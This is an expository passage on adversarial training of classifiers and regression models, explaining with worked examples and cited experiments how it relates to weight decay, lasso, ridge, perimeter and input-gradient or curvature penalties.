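As in the FGSM calculation, the most damaging perturbation under a max-norm budget moves every input value by the full $\varepsilon$, here in the direction that lowers the margin: $\delta_k=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_k)$. The lowest margin in the ball is therefore $m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which makes the worst-case loss

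$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

FGSM finds this perturbation exactly. As an example, take $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$. Then $\|w\|_1=3$, and the attack lowers every margin by 0.75:

| Input | Label | Clean score | Worst perturbation | Attacked score | Loss, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0.5)$ | $+1$ | $1.5$ | $(-0.25,\,+0.25)$ | $0.75$ | 0.201, 0.387 |
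| $(-1,\,-0.5)$ | $-1$ | $-1.5$ | $(+0.25,\,-0.25)$ | $-0.75$ | 0.201, 0.387 |

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this case in 2014 but printed $y$ in the wrong place. Their formula has $y(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-w\cdot x-b)$ in the exponent, which is correct only for $y=+1$. For the second input in the table, it would raise the margin to 2.25 and reduce the loss to 0.100, so the attack would help the model. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, pointed out the error.

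The derivation assumes that the score is linear in the input and that perturbed pixels can leave their valid range. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version for convex losses and any norm. If the attacker's budget is measured in another norm, the dual of that norm replaces $\|w\|_1$. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so a Euclidean budget gives $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

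### How this differs from weight decay

L1 weight decay adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the average loss. If $\|w\|_1$ grows a little, this cost rises at the constant rate $\lambda$. The adversarial loss of an example rises at the rate $\varepsilon p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the attacked input. In other words, each example sets its own penalty coefficient. With the weights above:

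| Clean margin | Wrong-class probability under attack | Effective coefficient $\varepsilon p$ |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 85% | 0.21 |
| 1.5 | 32% | 0.080 |
| 4 | 3.7% | 0.009 |
| 8 | 0.07% | 0.0002 |

The penalty fades for examples that the model classifies confidently even under attack, and approaches the full $\varepsilon$ for examples it gets badly wrong.

This also means that adversarial training may put no limit on the size of the weights. An attack changes the model's answer only if $m<\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, or equivalently if the max-norm distance to the decision boundary, $m/\|w\|_1$, is below $\varepsilon$. Both inputs in the first table are 0.5 from the boundary, twice the budget. Multiplying $w$ by ten doesn't change that distance, but it raises the attacked margin from 0.75 to 7.5 and cuts the loss from 0.387 to about 0.0006. Even larger weights bring the loss closer to zero, while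 a weight-decay penalty would grow in proportion. When the classes are far enough apart, the attack therefore influences where the boundary goes but doesn't keep the weights small.

If the budget $\varepsilon$ is large enough, the best weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the images. Setting the derivative of the average adversarial loss to zero at $w=0$ shows that this happens exactly when the mean images of the two classes differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ at every pixel. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this is always true at $\varepsilon=0.5$.

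### The 2014 comparison and a challenge to it

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training because its penalty remains even when the margin is large. They expected the difference to grow with more than two classes, because weight decay then penalises each class's weights as if the attacker could perturb each score separately, although a single perturbation usually can't do the most damage to all of them. They argued that weight decay overestimates the damage even more in deep networks.

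The evidence came from maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$. With L1 decay on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, and the network stayed stuck at more than 5% error on its training images. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but had no regularisation benefit.

Logistic regression makes the hundredfold difference between the two numbers less surprising. If the wrong-class probability under attack averaged 1% over the examples, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 would give an effective coefficient of 0.0025. But the comparison used a maxout network, so this calculation may not apply, and the comparison itself is weak evidence. Galloway and colleagues object that it gives one result from one trial, without making clear how long the training ran or whether weight decay was combined with adversarial training.

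They prefer weight decay, and explain the difference in terms of *translation* and *scaling*. The score equals $\|w\|_2\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed Euclidean distance from the input to the boundary. Under a Euclidean attack, the margin becomes

$$\|w\|_2\,\big(y\,d(x)-\varepsilon\big).$$

Adversarial training shifts every example by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay instead shrinks the factor $\|w\|_2$ that multiplies the examples' distances to the boundary, without changing the distances themselves. When that factor is large, the loss is almost zero for examples on the correct side, so the few on the wrong side determine the boundary. When it is small, all examples have similar influence, and the boundary is close to the one obtained by comparing an image with the average image of each class.

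They tested this with logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s, attacked by FGSM at $\varepsilon=0.25$. The first row is the result that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported for the same task:

| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay, random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay, random start | about 4% | 43% |
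| Adversarial (FGSM) | about 4% | about 29% |

Weight decay gives much of the benefit here. L1 decay does better than L2 decay, as expected, since L1 is dual to the norm of the attack. Adversarial training does better than L1 decay at about the same clean error. A stronger L1 penalty reduced the error under FGSM to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues doubt that the model would hold up against other attacks.

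Adversarial training had that problem too. The FGSM-trained model did no better than chance once an attacker set a small number of well-chosen pixels to 1, whereas the model with L2 decay was reasonably robust to both attacks. The dual norm may explain this, because a penalty on $\|w\|_1$ favours putting the weight on a few pixels. That makes it harder to change the score by altering every pixel slightly, but easier to change it by altering those few a lot.

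Galloway and colleagues also dispute that the penalty fades. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, they observed that most training took place where the loss is nearly linear, so the norm acted much like an added penalty and kept shrinking the weights. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, training failed. The formula allows for this, since the penalty fades only for examples that stay confidently correct under attack, and this model still got 29% of the attacked test images wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues had also written that fading is not guaranteed, and that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

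### One budget for the whole training set

For *support vector machines* (SVMs), a kind of linear classifier, one can get the norm out of the loss by changing the attacker's budget. SVMs use the hinge loss $\max(0,\,1-m)$, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, and usually add a penalty on the size of the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, gave the attacker a single budget $c$ to divide among all the training points. They proved that

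$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)+b)\big)\;=\;\sum_i\max(0,\,1-m_i)\;+\;c\,\|w\|_*,$$

where $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights. This holds for every $w$ and $b$, provided that no linear classifier gets all the training points right.

The proof starts from the fact that one unit of budget can raise the total loss by at most $\|w\|_*$, whichever points the attacker perturbs. At least one point is misclassified, so its hinge loss is already increasing linearly, and using the whole budget on that point raises the loss by exactly $c\|w\|_*$.

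Three points with margins 2, 0.5 and $-1$ show the difference from ordinary adversarial training. Let $\|w\|_*=2$ and the budget be 0.5:

| Attacker | Losses of the three points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0.5, 2 | 2.5 |
| One budget of 0.5 for all points | 0, 0.5, 3 | 3.5 |
| A budget of 0.5 for each point | 0, 1.5, 3 | 4.5 |

The shared budget adds exactly $0.5\times2=1$. With separate budgets, as in adversarial training, the attacker gains 1 on each of two points and nothing on the third, which has a large margin. The total increase depends on the margins, so it can't be written as a fixed coefficient times $\|w\|_*$ for all $w$.

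If a linear classifier can separate the training points, the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. For two points with margins of 3, the same shared budget would do no damage, but the penalty would still be 1. This matters for SVMs with a kernel, which are linear in a transformed version of the input, because the common Gaussian kernel always makes the transformed points separable. In the kernel version of the theorem, the perturbations also apply to the transformed points, not the original inputs.

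An SVM's penalty is therefore a form of adversarial training against a much weaker attacker. With 10,000 training points, the attacker has an average budget of only $c/10{,}000$ per point. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage when the disturbances aren't malicious, because training against an attacker who perturbs every point at once makes the classifier too cautious. They also use the equivalence to explain why the penalty improves accuracy on new data. If we treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, the penalty limits how much worse the classifier can do on it.

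### Linear regression

In regression, the target is a number and the loss is the squared residual, $r^2=(y-w\cdot x)^2$. A perturbation can change the prediction by anything from $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The attacker pushes the prediction away from the target, so the worst-case loss is

$$\big(|r|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2=r^2+2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

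For any linear model, adversarial training is exactly the same as adding two penalties to the mean squared error, whatever the data, as long as the perturbation leaves the target unchanged. The first penalty is a norm of the weights. Its coefficient is $2\varepsilon$ times the average size of the residuals over the training set, so it shrinks as the fit improves. The second is the square of that norm, with a constant coefficient $\varepsilon^2$.

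Ribeiro and colleagues compare this with two standard methods. *Ridge regression* adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the mean squared error, and the *lasso* adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables each, max-norm adversarial training also set weights to zero, and its weights followed almost the same path as the lasso's as the budget changed.

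Adversarial training and a penalty provably give the same solution when the targets are positive, the inputs average to zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its target. Every residual is then positive, and the average residual equals the average target $\bar y$ whatever the weights are. This fixes the coefficient of the weight norm at $2\varepsilon\bar y$. Max-norm adversarial training then has the same solution as the lasso for some $\lambda$, and Euclidean adversarial training has the same solution as ridge regression. No simple formula converts $\varepsilon$ into $\lambda$. If the inputs are instead distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar result holds approximately.

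#### Fitting the training data exactly

The similarity breaks down when the model has more weights than training examples. Many choices of weights then fit the training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, for every budget up to a certain threshold, adversarial training finds the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. The proof requires that no training input is a linear combination of the others. With the lasso or ridge regression, the weights approach such a solution only as the penalty goes to zero.

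One training example is enough to see why. Let $y=1$ and let $x$ have Euclidean length 1. The best $w$ is some multiple $\alpha x$, so under a Euclidean attack one has to minimise

$$|1-\alpha|+\varepsilon|\alpha| .$$

Between $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=1$, this is a straight line with slope $\varepsilon-1$. If $\varepsilon<1$ it slopes downwards and the minimum is at 1, a perfect fit. If $\varepsilon>1$ the minimum jumps to 0. Ridge regression gives $\alpha=1/(1+\lambda)$, which changes smoothly:

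| $\varepsilon$ or $\lambda$ | $\alpha$ from adversarial training | $\alpha$ from ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.48 |

With more examples, a range of budgets usually separates the perfect fit from the point where all weights become zero. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 inputs, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted threshold.

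Below the threshold, then, reducing the budget further doesn't change the weights, and the attack doesn't stop the model from fitting noise in the targets, which can make its predictions worse. When Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from 1,000 genetic markers, adversarial training with a well-chosen budget clearly beat the perfect fit with the smallest L1 norm. The difference shrank as they added more markers.

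#### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Adversarial training has a practical advantage over the lasso. To guarantee a small prediction error, the lasso needs a $\lambda$ proportional to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for max-norm adversarial training with an $\varepsilon$ that doesn't depend on the noise level. The expansion of the worst-case loss makes this plausible, because the coefficient $2\varepsilon|r|$ already grows with the residuals.

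The *square-root lasso*, an older method, minimises $\lambda\|w\|_1$ plus the square root of the mean squared error. This is also equivalent to training against an attacker, but this attacker has a separate budget for each input variable and divides it among all the examples. As with SVMs, the attack is equivalent to an added penalty because the budget is shared across the training set.

### A penalty that changes during training

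All of these results concern the final weights. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses how the weights change during training, for linear regression under Euclidean attacks. The inputs are high-dimensional and drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and each training step uses a new example.

Under these assumptions the residuals are Gaussian too, so their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$ times their root mean square, $\rho$. Differentiating the average adversarial loss then gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient plus a multiple of $w$, which is the form of a ridge regression update. With $q=\|w\|_2/\rho$, the learning rate grows by the factor

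$$1+0.80\,\varepsilon q,$$

and the ridge penalty has the strength

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+0.80\,\varepsilon/q}{1+0.80\,\varepsilon q}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$:

| Weights relative to residuals, $q$ | Learning rate multiplied by | Effective ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 4.08 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 0.06 |

If training starts with small weights and large residuals, the penalty is strong at first. It weakens as the fit improves, and the steps become larger. If $q$ converges, the weights converge to the ridge regression solution for the final penalty. The weight along an input direction with variance $v$ is then $v/(v+\lambda_{\text{eff}})$ times its true value. With a final penalty of 0.46, a direction with variance 4 keeps 90% of its weight and one with variance 0.1 keeps 18%.

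The match with ridge regression is exact for the average update. The random variation around that average differs slightly, but Sabelli bounds the effect by a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. In simulations, the two kinds of training followed nearly the same path. But nobody could set up the equivalent ridge regression in advance, because its penalty and learning rate depend at every step on the current weights and residuals.

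### Binary classifiers of any shape

For nonlinear classifiers, a norm of the weights may be a poor measure of how close the decision boundary comes to the data. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, therefore describe a classifier by the set $A$ of inputs it puts in class 1, instead of by its weights. $A$ can be any measurable set, a condition that rules out nothing in practice. The loss is the *0-1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

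Under this loss, the adversarial error is the clean error plus the boundary error, the same split with which the TRADES method begins. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray write the boundary error as a penalty:

$$\text{adversarial error}=\text{clean error}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A),$$

$$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(P\big[y=0,\ x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\big]+P\big[y=1,\ x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\big]\Big),$$

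where $A^c$ is everything outside $A$. The identity holds without any approximation for every budget, every way of measuring distance, and every distribution of the data, including a finite training set. It needs two classes, the 0-1 loss, copied labels and balls that exclude their outer edge.

$\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ stands for *perimeter*. A strip of width $\varepsilon$ along a curve has an area of roughly $\varepsilon$ times the curve's length, so dividing the probability in the strip by $\varepsilon$ gives something like a length. Bungert and colleagues call this perimeter nonlocal because it depends on the data in the whole strip, not just on the boundary.

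As a one-dimensional example, spread the inputs evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs above 0.5 belong to class 1 and those below to class 0, except for a small island of class 1 between 0.20 and 0.22. With a budget of 0.03, two classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Clean error | Right answers within 0.03 of a boundary | Adversarial error | Nonlocal perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true classes | 0% | 14% | 14% | 4.7 |
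| Ignores the island | 2% | 6% | 8% | 2 |

Fitting the island adds two boundary points. This puts the strips just outside it, which contain 6% of the data, and the whole of the narrow island within 0.03 of a boundary. Ignoring the island adds only 2% to the error. By the same calculation, adversarial training ignores any such island narrower than $4\varepsilon$, which is 0.12 here.

This is regularisation in a fairly literal sense, because it trades some clean accuracy for a simpler boundary. Whether it is an improvement depends on the copied labels. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition of robustness, the classifier that follows the true classes makes no errors, and the classifier that ignores the island is worse.

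Unlike weight decay, the perimeter depends on the data, and parts of the boundary with no data nearby add nothing to it. With one example at 0, another at 1 and a budget of 0.3, any boundary between 0.3 and 0.7 has a perimeter of zero. The budget $\varepsilon$ sets both the penalty's coefficient and the width of the strip, so changing it changes the penalty itself as well as its weight.

### Very small budgets

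As the budget shrinks, the strip gets thinner and the nonlocal perimeter approaches an ordinary one. Bungert and Stinson (2022) prove in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* that the limit is the length of the boundary, weighted by the data density at each point. In one dimension, where a boundary consists of separate points, the limit is the sum of the densities at those points. In two dimensions, the weighted perimeter is smallest when the boundary is short and runs through a region with little data.

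The weighting changes slightly where a density jumps. For example, if the two classes meet at 0, each with density 1 on its own side, a boundary exactly at 0 has a nonlocal perimeter of 2, because there are correctly classified points on both sides. If the boundary moves by a small fixed amount, the perimeter is 1 once $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that amount, because the points on one side are already misclassified. The limit uses the smaller value, 1.

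Several classifiers can have the lowest possible clean error, for instance if some inputs are equally likely to belong to either class. Bungert and Stinson show that, under further conditions, as the attack budget shrinks to zero, adversarial training converges to whichever of these classifiers has the smallest weighted perimeter.

Their theorem assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region, that the two class densities are bounded and not too irregular, and that their sum stays above some positive value throughout the region. Photographs are unlikely to satisfy the last condition, because most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur as photographs. The exact identity for a fixed budget doesn't need this condition.

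### From the identity to an algorithm

A yes-or-no classifier is hard to optimise directly. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray therefore also allow classifiers $u$ that output any number between 0 and 1, and replace the perimeter with

$$\mathrm{TV}_\varepsilon(u)=\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{y=0}\,\big(\sup_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u-u(x)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1_{y=1}\,\big(u(x)-\inf_{B_\varepsilon(x)}u\big)\big]\Big),$$

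where $\mathbf 1$ selects the examples of one class and $B_\varepsilon(x)$ is the ball around $x$. This *total variation* measures how much the output can move in the harmful direction within each ball. The new problem is convex, so it has no false minima, and its solutions lead back to solutions of the original one. One picks a threshold and assigns class 1 wherever $u$ is above it.

The maximum and minimum over the ball are still an obstacle because they don't always have a gradient. The usual justification for training anyway is Danskin's theorem, which requires the worst perturbation to be unique. In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) consider this assumption too strong for most real problems.

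The worst point in each ball can be replaced with a probability distribution over the ball. The highest average of $u$ under any such distribution equals the maximum of $u$ over the ball, but the average is linear in $u$, which makes it much easier to handle. If two points tie for worst, any mixture of them also attains the maximum. For continuous functions $u$, this gives an explicit description of the *subgradients* of the total variation, which replace the gradient where it does not exist.

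The result also turns the penalty into a game between $u$ and the distributions. Researchers in image denoising have long worked on a problem of the same form and have algorithms that provably converge on it. Bungert and Schmitt describe their paper as a first step and don't offer a training method for neural networks. One difficulty for such a method would be that the problem is convex in the classifier's outputs but not in the network's weights.

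## Does the penalty explanation hold for deep networks?

A smooth network behaves almost like a linear model close enough to any image, so adversarial training with small enough perturbations amounts to a penalty on the input gradient. It isn't obvious that the usual perturbation budgets are small enough for this to hold. Researchers have tested it by training networks with a penalty instead of an attack, then attacking the finished networks as hard as they can. Penalties match adversarial training at very small budgets. At the usual budgets, a good penalty recovers most of the robustness, but the best penalties also control how the gradient changes inside the perturbation ball, and some of them need a search of their own.

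### The loss to first order

FGSM rests on the approximation that a max-norm attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, put the same approximation into the training objective, for an attack measured in any norm:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\;\approx\;L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_* ,$$

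where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm. With the equal mix of clean and adversarial images that Goodfellow and colleagues used, the coefficient is $\varepsilon/2$. To minimise this penalty, one has to differentiate the input gradient again, this time with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun had proposed this in 1991 under the name *double backpropagation*, with the Euclidean norm, as a way to improve accuracy on new data.

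Logistic regression is an easy case for testing the approximation. The gradient has L1 norm $p\,\|w\|_1$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class on the clean input. For the weights $(2,-1)$, a margin of 1.5 and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the formula predicts a loss of 0.338 after the attack, and the exact value is 0.387. The score is linear in this model, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the loss function. In a deep network the score is also nonlinear, which is another source of error.

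Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. All the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. Using the L1 or the Euclidean norm in the penalty made little difference, because the two norms of the gradient were almost proportional.

This strongly supports the penalty explanation at the budget they tested, 0.5% of the pixel range. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about six times as large. They also found that gradients shrank on the training images during training but grew on the test images, so a penalty can work on the training set and still leave new images vulnerable.

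In the same analysis, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the damage from an attack at the start of training grows like $\sqrt d$ in most standard architectures, where $d$ is the number of pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had expected in 2014 that it would grow in proportion to $d$. The growth is slower because networks start training with weights scaled down to suit the number of inputs, typically by $1/\sqrt d$.

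### What the input gradient leaves out

The gradient at the clean image predicts the loss elsewhere in the ball only if it stays roughly constant there. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out what happens when it doesn't, for two classes and a loss that is locally quadratic. Let $g$ be the gradient, $\nu$ the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes. The smallest Euclidean perturbation $r^*$ that changes the answer then satisfies

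$$\|r^*\|\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right),$$

with equality when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Taking $c=1$ and assuming equality, the distance to the nearest error is:

| Curvature | Gradient of length 1 | Gradient of length 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Cutting the gradient to a tenth makes the network ten times as hard to attack if the loss has no curvature, but barely helps if the loss is strongly curved. In that case, even a gradient of zero would leave an error at distance 0.14. A penalty on the gradient therefore works only if the curvature is already low or falls along with the gradient.

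### How masked gradients can flatter a penalty

Small gradients can also make tests of robustness unreliable. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so if training makes it tiny or misleading, these attacks can fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Researchers call this *gradient masking* or *gradient obfuscation*. A gradient penalty is especially suspect because it directly changes the gradient that these attacks rely on.

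Even in the logistic model, the gradient penalty can be close to zero at an input where an attack succeeds. With the weights $(2,-1)$ and the budget of 0.25 as before, an input with a margin of 0.6 has a max-norm distance of 0.2 to the boundary, so an attack succeeds. The gradient there has an L1 norm of 1.06. Multiplying all the weights by 20 doesn't move the boundary, but it makes the model so confident on the clean input that the gradient's norm drops to 0.0004. The clean loss and the penalty both fall nearly to zero, while the loss at the attacked input is about 3. Adversarial training would act on that loss, which the gradient penalty fails to reflect. With slightly larger weights, single-precision arithmetic can round the gradient to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow.

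One can check for this by running the attack for more steps, using an attack that needs no gradients, or raising the budget until accuracy should reach zero. The standard AutoAttack combination includes a gradient-free attack for this reason. A penalty that gives robustness only against FGSM or a short PGD run hasn't passed these checks.

### The attack as a power iteration

A single gradient may also point in the wrong direction. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, studied what PGD's repeated steps add and found that adversarial training resembles a different penalty.

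Let $f(x)$ be the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and let $J$ be their Jacobian at $x$. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the outputs by about $J\delta$. Under a Euclidean budget, the largest possible change has length $\varepsilon\,\sigma(J)$, where $\sigma(J)$ is the *largest singular value* of $J$, the most that $J$ can stretch a vector of length 1. The standard way to find it is *power iteration*, which starts from a random direction $v$ and repeats two steps:

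1. Compute $Jv$, the resulting change in the outputs, and rescale it to length 1. Call the result $u$.
2. Compute $J^{\top}u$, rescale it to length 1, and use it as the new $v$.

Suppose $J$ stretches one input direction by 3 and a perpendicular one by 2, and $v$ starts halfway between them. $J$ stretches the initial $v$ by 2.55, and this rises to 2.86 after one round, 2.97 after two and 2.99 after three. PGD has the same structure. Its forward pass computes how the outputs have changed, its backward pass multiplies by $J^\top$, and the projection brings the result back to the permitted size.

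Roth and colleagues proved that the two procedures coincide exactly under these conditions:

- The network uses ReLU units, which return $\max(0,z)$ and make the network piecewise linear, and the whole ball lies inside one linear piece.
- The attack maximises a norm of the difference $f(x+\delta)-f(x)$, not the cross-entropy loss.
- The step size grows without limit, so that each projection discards the previous point and keeps only the new direction.

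Adversarial training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\varepsilon\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q\Big],$$

where $p$ is the norm of the budget, $q$ the norm on the outputs, and $\lambda$ the weight of the adversarial term. The proof covers the L1, Euclidean and max norms. For some combinations, including a max-norm budget with a Euclidean norm on the outputs, finding the true maximum is computationally intractable, so the theorem equates two search procedures and doesn't promise that either finds the worst perturbation.

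The second condition matters most for the comparison with ordinary adversarial training. It requires an attack that doesn't use the label, as in virtual adversarial training and TRADES. With cross-entropy, the label fixes the direction in which the attack pushes the outputs, so the iteration doesn't have to converge to the largest singular value. The first condition almost never holds exactly at the usual budgets, but Roth and colleagues measured the deviation from linearity and found that their adversarially trained networks stayed nearly linear for perturbations up to the training budget.

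The experiment testing the theorem used CIFAR-10, a seven-layer network and a Euclidean perturbation budget of 1.75. Each penalty was tuned until the clean accuracy was close to that of adversarial training, which matters because a network can often become more robust by giving up accuracy. Adversarial training had 83.6% clean accuracy, and the penalty on the largest singular value at each training image had 84.6%. Their accuracies under attack were about the same at every perturbation size tested. The result was similar for a much larger network, with clean accuracies of 91.8% and 91.3%.

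A third network was trained with a data-independent penalty on the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix. It reached 81.5% clean accuracy and was hardly more robust than an ordinary network. The product of the layers' largest singular values is an upper bound on $\sigma(J)$ everywhere, but it can be very loose. If one layer stretches the first direction by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse, the two together change nothing, yet the bound is 100. The bound also applies to regions that contain no images. A good robust classifier is flat around the data and steep in the gaps between the classes, and a global penalty discourages that steepness too.

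So the type of penalty matters a great deal, and weight decay's poor performance in the 2014 comparison is weak evidence about penalties in general. But the match between adversarial training and the local penalty has two weaknesses. First, the attacks in the main experiments used only ten iterations. Roth and colleagues write that more iterations led to the same conclusions, but all of these attacks follow gradients. Second, for numerical stability they preferred a version of the penalty that compares $f(x+\varepsilon v)$ with $f(x)$, where $v$ comes from power iteration. If they used it in these experiments, as their settings suggest, the network still trained on its response to perturbed images, and training took as much computation as with PGD. In that case, the experiment shows that one can find the perturbation from the Jacobian at the clean image, but not that one can train without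 the perturbation.

### Input-gradient penalties on ImageNet

Roth and colleagues also predicted that penalties on the input gradient would protect poorly against PGD, because computing a gradient is like a single round of power iteration. For years, experiments on large data sets mostly supported this prediction. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) was an exception, reporting results competitive with adversarial training. Its method avoids double backpropagation by estimating the penalty from the difference between the losses at two nearby inputs, and it trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Gradient-free attacks on these networks showed no sign of gradient masking.

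Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, then ran the comparison against a state-of-the-art baseline. They penalised the L1 norm of the input gradient on clean ImageNet pictures, using a Swin transformer, a modern image network, and tested it with AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
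|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial (3 PGD steps) | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised network never trained on a perturbed image, yet it reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at the usual ImageNet budget, with about 63% of the computation. The gap widens from 0.4 points to 4.5 as the budget grows, as expected if the linear approximation gets worse further from the image. Both methods were designed for a budget of 4/255, so adversarial training designed for a smaller budget might have a larger lead there. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by another 1.5 points. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the budget as far as 32/255, accuracy fell smoothly towards zero, which is some evidence against masking.

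They traced the earlier failures largely to ReLU units. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, and GeLU and SiLU are similar functions with the corner rounded off. They took one pretrained ResNet-50, swapped the units and trained each version in both ways:

| Units | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
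| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smoothing the ReLU's corner adds about 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty and one or two under adversarial training. With the penalty, the ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, so it failed to train rather than training well but being fragile. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the discontinuous input gradient of a ReLU network, because gradient descent on a penalty that contains this gradient is not guaranteed to make progress. The penalty did work on the small ReLU networks of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, perhaps because their tiny perturbation budget needed only a weak penalty.

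In another experiment, they penalised the gradient's direction instead of its size, so that the gradient would concentrate on the edges in each picture. This network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.8% clean accuracy. A penalty can apparently improve robustness by targeting a property other than gradient size, although the experiment did not prevent the gradient from shrinking as a side effect.

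### Penalising the curvature

If the linear approximation fails because the gradient changes, one can penalise that change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first confirmed that adversarial training reduces it. They took an ordinary ResNet-18, trained it on adversarial examples for another 20 passes through CIFAR-10, and found that the curvature of the loss around test images had dropped sharply. When the loss is nearly linear, a one-step attack is almost as effective as a 20-step attack, and the gap between the two did shrink. At a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

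Lower curvature might still be a side effect, so they tried to produce it without the attack. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

$$\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1 and $h$ a short distance. They chose this direction because the loss curves most steeply close to it. Training started from an ordinary network, and the test was 20-step PGD at 8/255:

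| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
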